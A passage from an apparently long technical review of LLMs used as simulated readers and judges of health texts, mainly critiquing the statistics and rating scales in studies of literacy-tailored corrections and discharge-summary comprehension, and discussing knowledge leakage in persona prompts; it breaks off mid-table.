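It also makes the comparison between methods uninformative. For the larger Llama model, the average over the three levels is 0.75 with instructions alone, 0.71 with retrieved evidence and 0.74 with the full system. On 88 texts, a difference of 0.01 is equivalent to the ratings of three or four corrections changing by one point. Song and colleagues acknowledge that instructions alone did slightly better than their system on this measure, and argue for the system on the basis of its politeness, readability and factual accuracy.

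Other models used as judges also bunch their scores, though not always in the same part of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that ratings cluster near the top and often tie. Two judges gave even rejected answers average ratings between 7 and 8. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), scores bunched towards the middle. On a set of essays scored from 0 to 1,000, models scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower.

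Some models use more of a rating scale than others. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which used models to grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems, found that the two GPT-OSS models used much of a ten-point scale, while the two Qwen3 models mostly gave scores near 10. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on a five-point scale for coherence, and each used at least four points. That is encouraging, but a judge could still give the same score nine times out of ten.

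### Whether the agreement carries over to better texts

The human check used corrections from the small model, and these varied much more than those in most of the later comparisons. According to the automatic fact-checker, only 54% were factually correct, compared with 87% for the larger Llama model. Some were probably so poor that almost any careful rater would have given them low ratings. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes the same point about search engines. A high correlation is easier to get when the systems being compared are very different, even if the judge cannot tell the best ones apart.

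A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much the correlation would fall on more uniform texts. If *r* is the original correlation and *u* is the new spread of the model's ratings divided by the old spread, the new correlation is

*r*′ = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

For the low-literacy reader, *r* is 0.68 and the spread for the small model's corrections is 0.17. The spread for the larger model's corrections, written from the same kind of instructions, is 0.03, so *u* is about 0.18 and the correlation falls to about 0.16. For the trained system's low-level corrections, where the spread is 0.07, the correlation would be about 0.36. The formula assumes that people who see texts with the same simulated rating disagree as much in the new set as in the old one, which may be wrong. The trained system's high-level corrections all got the same simulated score, so no correlation exists under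 any assumption, and kappa is zero unless the other rater also gives every text the same score.

The agreement may also not carry over to other kinds of reply. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) compared 12 freely downloadable models with experts on 1,400 replies to hateful posts. Linear weighted kappa never exceeded 0.19, although Spearman's correlation reached 0.43. Four of the models gave every reply the lowest possible score in 47 of their 48 combinations of model, prompt and question.

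This does not contradict the results for health misinformation, because GPT-4o-mini was not among the 12 models, none of them was simulating a reader, and the experts' scores had little variety (95% of their coherence ratings were a 1 or a 2), which tends to lower kappa. But it shows how far agreement can fall on a similar task. Alali and colleagues also found that models agreed with each other much more than with experts. In one test, two models had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but neither had more than 0.21 with the experts. Checking GPT-4o-mini against another model would therefore have been a poor substitute for checking it against the six people.

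### Ratings of corrections written for someone else

The table below gives the full cross-level ratings from Song and colleagues, all for corrections by the larger Llama model.

| Method and level of the correction | Low-literacy reader | Medium-literacy reader | High-literacy reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone, low | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Instructions alone, medium | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
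| Instructions alone, high | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| With retrieved evidence, low | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| With retrieved evidence, medium | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| With retrieved evidence, high | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Trained system, low | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Trained system, medium | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Trained system, high | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

*Average simulated ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.*

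Because the rubrics differ between readers, ratings are comparable only within a column. With instructions alone, the low-literacy reader rates high-level corrections 0.8 points lower than low-level ones on the original scale. The drop is 1.1 points with retrieved evidence and 0.5 with the trained system. GPT-4o-mini with the low-literacy prompt therefore rates complex corrections lower than simple ones. This is a useful minimum, though Flesch's formula can also be used to distinguish them.

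The low- and medium-literacy readers give almost the same ratings. Their averages never differ by more than 0.07, or about 0.3 points, and are the same for low-level corrections under all three methods. The medium-literacy reader doesn't clearly prefer medium-level corrections under any method. Song and colleagues suggest that such readers may sometimes like simpler texts because these are more accessible, and propose aiming for the easier end of each range in future. That may be good advice, but the similar wording of the low and medium rubrics could also explain the result.

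Most importantly, the researchers report no human ratings of corrections meant for a literacy level other than the rater's. Real people with low health literacy might give the high-level corrections a 2, or might be impressed by the scientific vocabulary and give them a 4. The study could have tested whether the simulated gaps between levels resemble real ones by having its six raters rate all 150 corrections. The wider range of texts would also have made it harder to reach agreement by giving everything a 4.

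### How later work has used the results

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with a larger panel. Song and colleagues acknowledge that three levels are too coarse, that their mostly automatic evaluation does not fully capture how real users perceive or benefit from the corrections, and that they need ratings from more varied groups of people.

Some later descriptions of the study are less cautious. Anirban Saha Anik, a co-author of the study by Song and colleagues, writes on a web page about it that "audiences rate responses highest when counterspeech matches their literacy level", but GPT-4o-mini simulated all of those audiences. *Ask or Answer*, a 2026 paper from the same research group, cites the earlier study as evidence that corrections tailored to literacy are more effective, although that study did not test whether any correction changed a real reader's mind.

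The new paper also uses GPT-4o-mini to simulate a social media user who believes a false claim, while another model, Mistral Large, rates how well a chatbot responds. The researchers changed the scale to allow decimals and divided the top of the range into narrower bands, which could reduce compression. But they checked the ratings against those of three PhD students in health informatics, not people at each literacy level. After rounding to half points, Mistral Large's ratings of overall quality exactly matched the students' average on 73% of 100 replies. The match was 51% for whether the evidence was useful and understandable for the intended user, the criterion closest to perceived clarity.

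In a small test with real readers, six people compared 50 pairs of replies, each with one from the new chatbot and one from an older method that always asks a fixed number of questions first. They chose the new chatbot 80% of the time. The exception was the only person in the lowest literacy group, who was also the only one with a strong belief in the false claims. This reader preferred the older method because its replies were easier to process, less confrontational and less reliant on official authority. Mistral Large's ratings for strong believers, by contrast, had favoured the new chatbot in all nine combinations of dataset and underlying model. One such reader is too few to tell whether literacy, belief or personal taste explains the difference.

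## Worked example: four models and 99 people reading discharge summaries

Song and colleagues used six human raters and never compared a simulated reader with people at a different literacy level. Ma and colleagues used 99 people, tested four models, and measured how much people from the same background disagree with each other. The models were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. Each model answered questions about hospital discharge summaries while playing people from various backgrounds. The groups differ in education, not measured health literacy, so the results apply to health literacy only to the extent that education is a proxy for it.

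Ma and colleagues conclude that models can often reproduce a group's typical answer, most reliably when education defines the group. They recommend that hospitals use models to screen drafts but keep human readers. This recommendation is sensible, but the paper's tables don't support the claim about education.

### The summaries, the questions and the readers

The four summaries come from MIMIC-IV, a large database of anonymised hospital records. The researchers chose one for each combination of length and difficulty, and judged difficulty from the abbreviations, jargon and sentence length. An earlier preprint on the same experiment, by Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), shows what the summaries contained.

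| Type | What the summary tells the patient |
|---|---|
| Short and difficult | You have an ulcer in the duodenum; take pantoprazole until your follow-up visit |
| Long and simple | Call the doctor about fever, chest pain or breathlessness; no swimming for four weeks; no driving on narcotics |
| Long and difficult | Keep the splint on and dry; take aspirin for two weeks; "NWB left lower extremity" (put no weight on the left leg) |
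| Short and simple | Shower with a dressing over the drain site; no heavy lifting; come back if anything worries you |

The labels are rather loose. In the preprint's illustration, the "long and simple" summary has about 35 words and the "short and difficult" one has 34, although the illustration may be abridged. The study also used only one summary of each type, so it can't separate the effect of type from that of topic. A model could do badly on the short, difficult summary because of its difficulty or just because it contains the word "duodenum".

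Participants came from Prolific, an online research panel. Each read three of the four summaries while imagining being the patient, and could look back at the text when answering. Each summary therefore had about 74 readers, roughly half of them graduates. The participants were sitting at a computer, whereas doctors wrote the summaries for patients who had recently been in intensive care. Real patients may find the same text harder, so a model that matched this panel perfectly could still overestimate how well patients would understand it.

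Two of the ten questions about each summary are about perception. One asks how clear the summary is, from "very clear" to "not clear at all", and the other asks how difficult it is, from "extremely easy" to "extremely difficult". Ma and colleagues call the other eight "information questions". Four of these offer answers such as "yes", "I don't know" and "not provided", and the other four let people tick several items from a list, such as the symptoms that should prompt a call to the doctor.

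The information questions measure whether readers think they know something, which is not quite the same as tested comprehension. A confident reader who has misunderstood the diagnosis will still answer yes to "Do you know your diagnosis?" The researchers compare the models' answers with people's, not with the correct ones, so a close match doesn't show how much the models or the people understood.

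The simulated readers also had a different mix of backgrounds from the real ones. Ma and colleagues used every combination of traits equally often, so a third of the simulated readers were 65 years old. Only one of the 99 people was 65 or over.

### How far the models were from people

The main measure is the distance between the model's most common answer and that of the matching group of people, averaged over questions. The split-half baseline is the same measure, taken between two random halves of the human group.

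| | Perception: no degree | Perception: degree | Information: no degree | Information: degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.63 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.38 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| People (split-half) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

*Average distance between most common answers, from Ma and colleagues. Lower is closer.*

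Every model is further from people than the baseline in all four columns. If anything, the comparison favors the models. Each half in the baseline contains only about 18 people per summary, so its most common answer is less stable than the whole group's, which is used to judge the models.

With only eight perception questions (two for each summary), one step on one question moves the average by 0.125. Over all eight questions, Sonnet 4.5 was 13 steps away from people without a degree and six steps away from graduates, which is a clear difference. For Opus 4.6, the totals are 11 and 10, and a single person changing their answer could close the gap if two answers were nearly tied.

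The same arithmetic weakens one of the study's main findings, that every model comes closer to graduates than to other people on the information questions. For both Claude models, the difference is a single step on one of the 32 questions. When Ma and colleagues used expected distance, which uses all the answers and not just the most common one, both Claude models were slightly closer to people without a degree.

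The researchers also report that all four models matched people better on information than on perception. The table supports this for people without a degree. On perception, the models were about three to four times as far from this group as its two halves were from each other, compared with 1.5 to 2 times on information. The opposite was true for graduates, at 1.2 to 1.9 times on perception and 1.6 to 2.4 times on information. Sonnet 4.5 was further from people on information than on perception in six of the seven groups for which the researchers give figures, including men, women and people who seldom see a doctor.

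The two kinds of question also have scales of different lengths. The largest possible distance is 4 on a perception question and averages about 2.9 on an information question, so distances on perception can be larger. Divided by these maximums, GPT-4.1's distances from graduates are 0.28 for perception and 0.27 for information.

Sonnet 4.5's expected distance from graduates on perception (0.85) is below the split-half baseline (0.93), but a model gets a lower distance by keeping to the middle of people's answers.

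### A reader more pessimistic than the people

Sonnet 4.5's ratings were far from those of people without a degree because, when simulating such a reader, the model usually gave the second or third answer on clarity and rated every summary "somewhat difficult". People without a degree most often called three of the four summaries "very clear", and their most common difficulty rating was "somewhat easy" for all four.

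The model simulated readers with less schooling as finding the text harder, but the real readers did not report this pattern. The gap was widest on the ulcer summary. Sonnet 4.5 exactly matched the graduates' most common answers to both perception questions, but its answers for the other group were off by a total of three steps.

Panda offers a plausible explanation. A model playing a poor reader has no difficulty with the text, and gives the kind of answer that accompanies descriptions of difficulty in its training text. Poor readers write very few of those descriptions. Most come from teachers, doctors and researchers, who have little reason to mention the many leaflets that gave poor readers no trouble.

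The people may have been overconfident. Someone can find the ulcer summary very clear and still not know where the duodenum is, so Sonnet 4.5 might have been nearer to what these readers understood than to what they reported. The study can't settle this without marking people's answers against the text. Even so, Sonnet 4.5 failed as a simulated reader here, because it was asked to rate clarity and did not reproduce people's ratings.

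A program that ignored the persona and the summary and always chose the second answer would have matched people without a degree more closely than Sonnet 4.5 did. On difficulty, it would match their most common answer on all four summaries. On clarity, it would be one step away on the three summaries they called very clear. Its average distance would be 3 ÷ 8, or 0.38, if their most common clarity answer on the remaining summary was the second one, and 0.50 if it was the third. Sonnet 4.5's was 1.63. The model mostly chose the second answer when playing a graduate, so its graduate persona probably represents people without a degree better than the persona written for them.

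This kind of error would lead hospital staff to waste effort rewriting summaries that readers already find clear. Staff might also conclude that less educated patients need a separate version when both groups would have been content with the same one.

### Information that people said was missing

On other questions, Sonnet 4.5 seemed to make the opposite mistake. Ma and colleagues report that, for every summary except the one about the ulcer, it almost always marked facts as found when 54% to 87% of people said they were not provided. They call this identification optimism and conclude that models overestimate how easily patients can extract information.

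One model could be too pessimistic about how clear readers find a summary and too optimistic about how well they pick out facts, because a persona can change how the model describes its own understanding without making it worse at finding information. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), simulated children likewise answered almost every question in a reading test correctly, while real pupils averaged 69%. A hospital that relied on such a model would conclude that patients feel lost but know their medicines, when the reverse may be true.

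However, the main evidence for identification optimism is in serious doubt, because it depends on what answer B meant. Ma and colleagues label B "Yes, identified" when they describe this result, but elsewhere in the paper they list the answers to these questions in the order "Yes", "I don't know" and "Not provided", which would make B "I don't know". The questionnaire in their 2025 preprint also has "I don't know" as answer B.

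The summaries support that reading. As shown in the preprint, the three in question don't include a diagnosis, and the shortest doesn't mention any medicine. A reader asked "Do you know your diagnosis?" could reasonably answer either "I don't know" or "Not provided". If B meant "I don't know", then Sonnet 4.5 and the people were mostly reporting the same missing information in different words. In that case, the model would also have used "I don't know" far more often than people did on these questions, although the study found that models generally use it too little.

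Another question gives firmer evidence. When asked about other prescriptions, Sonnet 4.5 always chose A on two of the summaries. Under both versions of the labels, A means that the reader found other prescriptions in the summary, but between 50% and 80% of people said the summary provided none. One of the two summaries mentions only a dressing, which the model may have counted as a prescription.

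The error, if real, may not affect all models. On the four questions with these answers, Opus 4.6 gave people's most common answer 83% of the time, compared with 24% for Sonnet 4.5. Ma and colleagues nevertheless say that all four models overestimated what patients could find, although their detailed analysis covers only Sonnet 4.5.

They partly blame the single-letter format, but "I don't know" and "Not provided" had letters of their own. The format probably did more harm on questions that allowed several answers, which make up at least four of the seven on which Sonnet 4.5 was furthest from people. The largest gap, scored as four steps, was on the question about when to call the doctor. People's ticks were split almost equally between fever (34%), chest pain (33%) and shortness of breath (32%), as they would be if most people had ticked all three. Sonnet 4.5 always answered "all of the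 above", which may be nearly the same answer.

The calculation also treats the answer letters on these questions as a scale, so fever counts as further from "all of the above" than shortness of breath does. Listing the symptoms in a different order would change the distance without changing anyone's opinion. For questions like this, it is better to let the model choose several answers too, and compare the share of people and of simulated readers who chose each one.

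### Whether education is the best-simulated trait

Ma and colleagues varied the simulated readers' education, sex, and how often they visited a doctor or an emergency room. They conclude that education is the trait that models simulate most reliably. Averaging their figures for the two groups in each pair gives a different result for perception.

| | Education | Sex | Doctor visits | Emergency room visits (low only) |
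|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.31 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.19 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.13 |

*Average distance from people on the perception questions, calculated from Ma and colleagues. Only three people visited an emergency room often, so the last column covers only those who did not.*

On the questions closest to perceived clarity, education has the largest distance for every model, so it is the worst-simulated trait. On the information questions, the order of the traits depends on the model. Education is the best-simulated trait for Opus 4.6 and the worst for GPT-4.1, but the differences are small.

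Even a short distance would not have shown that the models reproduced the effect of education. People with and without a degree had the same most common answer on 33 of the 40 questions, so a model that ignored the persona and always gave the most common answer would match both groups on those 33.

To explain their result, Ma and colleagues similarly suggest that a model can match both education groups by defaulting to a plausible answer for the general population. But the persona would then contribute nothing, which is a reason to doubt that the model simulates education well. The seven questions on which the groups differ could show whether the persona affects the model's answers. For each of them, the researchers could report whether the answer changed with the persona and whether it changed in the right direction. Seven questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but they would be a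 more relevant test than an average over all 40.

Education also explains little of why people disagreed. On the perception questions, two randomly chosen people from the same education group gave the same answer only 37% or 38% of the time. Most of the variation was between people with similar schooling, and a persona that specifies only schooling and a few other demographic facts cannot reproduce it.

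### Asking for reasons, and the missing negative answers

The researchers also tested whether models answer more like people when the models explain their reasoning first. They used the information questions on the ulcer summary and the perception questions on the splint summary, the two sets of questions where models and people had differed most. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 answered each question 13 times with an explanation and 13 times without.

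| | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0847 | 0.0289 | 66% |
| Information, GPT-5.2 | – | – | Under 1% |
| Perception, Sonnet 4.5 | 0.1383 | 0.1383 | None |
| Perception, GPT-5.2 | 0.1887 | 0.1539 | 18% |

*Jensen-Shannon divergence from people's answers, from Ma and colleagues, who describe GPT-5.2's change on information only as negligible.*

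The 66% reduction is the most impressive figure in the study, but it is hard to interpret because the researchers appear to have pooled the letters from all eight information questions before comparing the model with people. Suppose everyone answers A to one question and B to another, and a model answers B to the first and A to the second. The model matches no one on either question, but the divergence is zero because half of its letters are As and half are Bs, just like people's. When Sonnet 4.5 reasoned, it may have come closer to people on individual questions, or its errors may have balanced out better. On the question about when to call the doctor, reasoning changed its main answer from B (77% of the time) to A (77%), which is a large change given that the model was only asked for an explanation.

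The test used a single default persona with no particular background, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helps a model imitate people with little education.

Reasoning did not help the models reproduce the answers of people who found the text hard. On the splint summary, 23% of people's answers to the perception questions were C or D, the less favourable options, but neither model gave a C or a D, with or without reasoning. The small sample is unlikely to explain this, because a model with a 23% chance of giving a C or D each time would give 26 answers in a row without one only about once in 900 attempts.

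Sonnet 4.5 can give such answers. In the role of someone without a degree, it kept choosing D on difficulty. It usually rated the splint summary difficult in that role, but never did without it. The persona moved nearly all of the model's answers from one end of the scale towards the other, while the answers from people in both education groups were spread along it. It would be useful for a hospital to know that about a quarter of the answers were unfavourable and to have some idea why. Neither version of the simulated reader provides this, and averaging the two would not help, because there is no reason to think that the right mixture for one summary would be right for the next.

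### What changed from the 2025 preprint

The 2025 preprint tested only GPT-4, with personas that mentioned a single trait, such as having no college degree. It measured how often the model's answer matched the human group's. On the information questions, GPT-4 matched people with more education 88% of the time and people with less education 72% of the time, compared with 28% for random guessing. The gap between genders on the same questions was larger, with a match of 97% for men and 44% for women.

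The newer models show no such pattern. On information, the distances from men and from women differ by at most 0.13, and which is larger depends on the model. On perception, GPT-4.1 was further from men (1.25) than from women (0.63). In the preprint, GPT-4 had also matched men less often than women on perception (25% against 37.5%), a difference of only one question in eight. GPT-4.1's expected distances for the two sexes differ by only 0.03, so its gap probably comes from a few questions on which two answers were almost equally common.

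The gender result is doubtful because men and women answered so similarly, sharing the most common answer on 35 of the 40 questions. GPT-4 answering as a man matched men's most common answers on 97% of the 32 information questions, or 31, so it would also have matched women's on at least 26. Answering as a woman, it matched women's on only 14. Unless something went wrong in the analysis, GPT-4 must have changed its answers to at least 12 questions about what a discharge summary contained because the prompt described a woman. This assumes that both papers use the same human answers, which the nearly identical age and education figures suggest. The preprint also lists 58 men and 35 women, while the 2026 paper lists 58 women and 35 men. One of them must be wrong, but swapping the labels would not explain the result.

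In December 2025, the version of *Simulating the Patient's Perspective* submitted to the journal (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still gave the 88%, 97% and 44% figures in its abstract. It called the last two accuracy, although they measure agreement with other readers, who may have been mistaken. By publication in October 2026, the researchers had replaced these figures with the results for four models and added the split-half baseline. They kept the conclusion that education is simulated best.

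The 2026 study has more models and simulated answers than the preprint, but it seems to rely on the same 99 people and four summaries. Agreement between the two versions is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies with separate groups of readers would be. For example, both versions found that the models' answers were bunched together on questions where people's were spread out. GPT-4 never called the splint summary difficult, although 30% of people did. Seeing this pattern in both versions makes it more likely that the problem affects several generations of models, but not that it would appear with other readers or texts.

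Repeating the detailed analysis of Sonnet 4.5 has become difficult. The paper identifies the version it used by a date in October 2024, which is probably a mistake, because Anthropic's *Choosing a model* dates Sonnet 4.5 to September 2025 and gives the October 2024 date to an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* set 30 November 2026 as the date for withdrawing Sonnet 4.5 from the company's own API, less than six weeks after the study appeared.

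## Testing whether the model can read as someone who knows less

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated discharge summaries as difficult when it played a reader without a degree, but the model still knew everything it had known without the persona. Knowledge leakage occurs when a simulated reader's answers reflect knowledge that the described person would not have.

### Why a capable model reads too well

Suppose a leaflet says "Call us if you develop dyspnoea". A woman who has never seen the word won't know what to watch for, but a language model already associates it with shortness of breath. To simulate her, the model has to predict that she wouldn't know the word, infer how she would understand the sentence without it, and rate the sentence on that basis. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this difficulty the competence paradox.

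Some models told to act as a less able person change their style but mostly still give correct answers. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) told seven models to solve 100 maths problems as a pupil who makes careless errors, counts on fingers and gives up easily. OpenAI's o1 still got 99% right, the same as with no persona. But its answers read very differently from those it gave as a strong pupil, and another model scored the contrast at 2.7 out of 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 99% to 74%, and to 27% when the researchers asked it to check that its answers were weak enough. These are old models, and some could evidently get problems wrong on request, but the prompts did not control how many or which ones.

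A more detailed description does not prevent the problem. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines simulated pupils that teachers use to practise their skills. Each pupil had a written profile of what it knew, what it misunderstood and how it reasoned. The researchers classified departures from these profiles in 130 conversations, each of which contained at least one. In the three lessons they studied, 37%, 67% and 55% of departures showed knowledge or methods that the pupil should not have had. Between 8% and 12% showed a pupil noticing its own misconception, or learning from the teacher when the profile did not allow it. Because the researchers selected conversations with departures, these figures show how the simulated pupils depart from their profiles but not how often.

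They then replayed moments at which GPT-5.3-chat had shown more ability than its profile allowed. When the model saw only the teacher's question, it did so again in 62% of attempts in a subtraction lesson and 22% in a science lesson. When it also saw the earlier conversation, the rates rose to 70–90% for subtraction and 33–47% for science. Having GPT-5.5 reason for longer helped slightly with isolated questions but made the problem more frequent in conversation. It is therefore safer to start a new conversation for each leaflet, and for each question about it.

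### Norwegian pupils and a limit on memory

A reading test can measure the problem more precisely, because every question has a correct answer and real readers have already taken the test. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Krisztian Balog and Arild Michel Bakken used 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 to 750 questions on 156 short texts. They split the pupils in half by school class and compared the models with one half. They also compared the two halves with each other to see how much groups of real pupils differ.

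The pupils in the comparison half answered 68.7% of questions correctly on average. Six models told to answer as a typical fifth-grader, who "may not always answer correctly", scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Writing the prompt in Norwegian barely changed the scores of the two models tested that way. The models' scores were also bunched near the top, while the pupils' were spread out. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the distribution of pupils' scores was between 0.63 and 0.77 for the models and 0.52 for random guessing, so guessing came closer to the pupils than any model did, even though it got only 38% of questions right.

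Balog and Bakken tried to fix this by controlling what the model sees when it answers. The model first reads the text, without seeing the questions, and writes down at most four separate statements from it. The program then removes the text, and the model has to answer a question from those statements alone. If the answer depends on a fact it didn't write down, the model has to guess or work it out. This imitates a child who reads the text once and remembers a little of it. In another version, the model sees the question first and searches the text for at most two relevant statements, like a child who scans for the answer.

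The table gives the results for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, a small Google model that came closest to the pupils' scores under the four-statement limit.

| Method | Gap from pupils' average score | Divergence from pupils' score distribution | Correlation with pupils on question difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other half of the pupils | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 0.309 | 0.518 | 0.41 |
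| Persona alone | 0.285 | 0.713 | 0.29 |
| Persona told to get about two-thirds right | 0.073 | 0.106 | 0.34 |
| Persona, with correct answers changed at random | 0.001 | 0.093 | 0.27 |
| Four statements from one reading | 0.031 | 0.086 | 0.30 |
| Two statements for each question | 0.238 | 0.470 | 0.45 |

*Results from Balog and Bakken, with scores expressed as proportions from 0 to 1.*

The four-statement limit greatly improved the distribution of scores, reducing the divergence to between 0.09 and 0.19 across all six models. But it worked almost as well to randomly change some of the persona's correct answers to wrong ones until its average score matched the pupils'. A realistic spread of scores is therefore weak evidence that a model reads like a child.

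The last column matters more to someone revising a text, because it shows whether the model tends to get the same questions wrong as the pupils. Random guessing gets a correlation of 0.41 because of the types of question. A guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question and much less often when the reader has to tick every correct box, the type pupils found hardest. None of the six models reached 0.41 with the persona alone or with the four-statement limit. Four reached it when they searched for two statements per question, but they still answered far too many questions correctly. The memory limit can give a model about the right number of mistakes, but most of them are probably not the ones a child would make.

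It hardly mattered which four statements the model kept. The results were about as good when it listed twelve and the program kept four at random. Simply telling the model to be a below-average reader who gets about two-thirds of questions right also worked fairly well for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, but had almost no effect on Llama-3.3-70B. To use that instruction, a researcher first has to test real readers to find the right proportion.

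In this test, OpenAI's and Google's more capable models each matched the pupils less closely than their smaller counterparts did. But Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally kept to their profiles better. The difference may come from the prompts. A strong model can follow a profile that spells out a misconception, but the prompt "a typical 10-11 year old" leaves it to work out what such a child would miss.

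### What carries over to adults

The basic failure very likely also occurs when a model simulates adults with low health literacy, because a persona prompt cannot remove the model's medical knowledge or reading skill. The idea of withholding part of the text applies to these readers too. A program could let the model keep only four statements from a leaflet and then ask it when to take the tablets.

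The four-item limit is harder to transfer to readers with low health literacy. Four is an estimate of how many items an adult can hold in mind, and Balog and Bakken treat it as an upper bound for a ten-year-old. It would apply equally to a cardiologist and a patient who left school at fifteen. To represent low health literacy, a researcher would have to find out how much such readers retain from a leaflet, and retention may not be the main way they differ from other adults.

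Vocabulary is the most obvious of these. A model may translate "renal impairment" into plain words while writing its notes, just as it may when explaining a rating, and then the step meant to make it a worse reader has removed the jargon. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that their model selects facts skilfully and paraphrases them accurately, which children often fail to do. The low-literacy patient that Jang and colleagues describe also misinterprets numbers, but a model that has kept "every eight hours" in its notes is unlikely to turn it into "eight times a day".

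Adults at home can usually look at a leaflet again, so the version that searches for each answer may suit them better than the one that reads it once. The Norwegian study also tested comprehension, not perceived clarity. Someone who remembers four things from a leaflet may be satisfied with it, so a model with a realistic memory could still rate leaflets differently from people.

### Real items and invented twins

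Ratings have no correct answers, so it is harder to see when the model's own knowledge leaks into them. Asking the simulated reader whether it knows something isn't a reliable check either, because the model can deny knowledge that still affects its ratings. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) got around this problem in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* by pairing real items with invented ones.

They collected obscure products, chemicals, brands and organisations, and recorded whether the known facts about each were favourable or unfavourable. For each real item, they invented a twin with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a fibre supplement. They discarded 697 of 1,158 candidate twins because at least one tested model claimed to recognise them. A persona then rated the real item and its twin on the same seven-point scale, such as safety or likelihood of buying. If the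 persona knows nothing about either, the two ratings should be about the same.

In a separate check, the researchers told personas that they had never heard of a particular item, then asked whether they knew it. Two models each answered 96 of these questions, covering 24 real items, and never claimed to know an item. But under the same instruction, five models rated favourable real items an average of 0.32 points higher than their twins (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41). The difference was positive for every model, ranging from 0.19 to 0.41, and for 72 of the 88 items.

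For unfavourable items the average difference was only 0.08, which seems reassuring until we look at the kinds of item separately. Personas rated household chemicals and food additives 0.36 points below their twins, but brands and organisations 0.44 points above. Lee and colleagues suggest that two effects are at work. Knowing that an item exists may raise its rating whatever the facts are, and knowing the facts may move the rating in their direction. If *d*₊ is the real-minus-twin difference for favourable items and *d*₋ the difference for unfavourable ones, the two effects are estimated by

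familiarity = (*d*₊ + *d*₋) ÷ 2

content = (*d*₊ − *d*₋) ÷ 2

For household chemicals, *d*₊ is 0.285 and *d*₋ is −0.565, so familiarity is −0.14 and content is 0.43. For brands, familiarity is 0.57 and content is −0.06. The formulas assume that familiarity affects both kinds of item equally and that good and bad facts have equally strong effects, which may not be true. But the change of direction appears in the ratings themselves, and an overall average would have hidden it.

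The main weakness is that no real people rated the items. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk might still guess from "husk" that it comes from a plant, and rate it higher than something called "humb". Part of the 0.32-point difference may therefore come from a sensible inference that a real reader would also make. The difference is also small compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between favourable and unfavourable items when the persona is an expert. It could still matter when a researcher uses a cutoff, or compares two drafts whose ratings differ by a third of a point.

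### Adapting the test to medical terms

For a simulated reader, the question is whether a sentence seems clearer because the model knows a word that the reader does not. A researcher could write each sentence in three versions that differ only in one term:

- "Do not drive if you have had fainting."
- "Do not drive if you have had syncope."
- "Do not drive if you have had morcope."

Syncope is the medical term for fainting, and "morcope" is invented. The twin should resemble a medical term without looking like a misspelling of the real one, because a model may silently correct a misspelling. As in the original test, the researcher should first ask every model whether it recognises the twin, and discard the twin if any model does.

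The model rates the clarity of each sentence in a new conversation, once without a persona and once as a reader with low health literacy who has never seen the term. People with low health literacy give their own ratings, and each person sees only one version of a sentence. The ratings below are invented.

| Reader | Plain word | Real term | Invented twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no persona | 4.8 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
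| Model, low-literacy persona | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| People with low health literacy | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

*Invented average clarity ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.*

Without a persona, the model rates the real term 2.4 points above the twin. With the persona, the difference falls to 0.8, so a third of the advantage of knowing the word remains. People with low health literacy also rate the real term higher, by 0.5 points, because some of them know "syncope", perhaps from having experienced it. The model's difference is therefore about 0.3 points too large. The plain-word column shows whether the persona has just made the model rate every sentence lower.

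The test needs many terms, because results vary more between terms than between repeated ratings of one term. The average from Lee and colleagues had a margin of error of about 0.08 with 88 items. With 30 equally variable terms, it would be about 0.14. The researcher should also report common and rare terms separately, in case leaks in opposite directions cancel out.

Patients may rate a sentence as clear because they have misunderstood a familiar word such as "negative" or "benign", and invented twins cannot detect this. For those words, the researcher has to ask both people and the model what the sentence means and compare their mistakes.

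### Seeming to have low health literacy

Many researchers check a simulated user by asking people whether the portrayal is convincing. *Ask or Answer* does this carefully. Three PhD students each read 100 dialogues between a chatbot and a user played by GPT-4o-mini, along with the profile of health literacy and belief the model was supposed to follow. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the user matched the profile (persona accuracy) and how steadily the user kept to it (persona consistency).

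| | Persona accuracy | Persona consistency |
|---|---|---|
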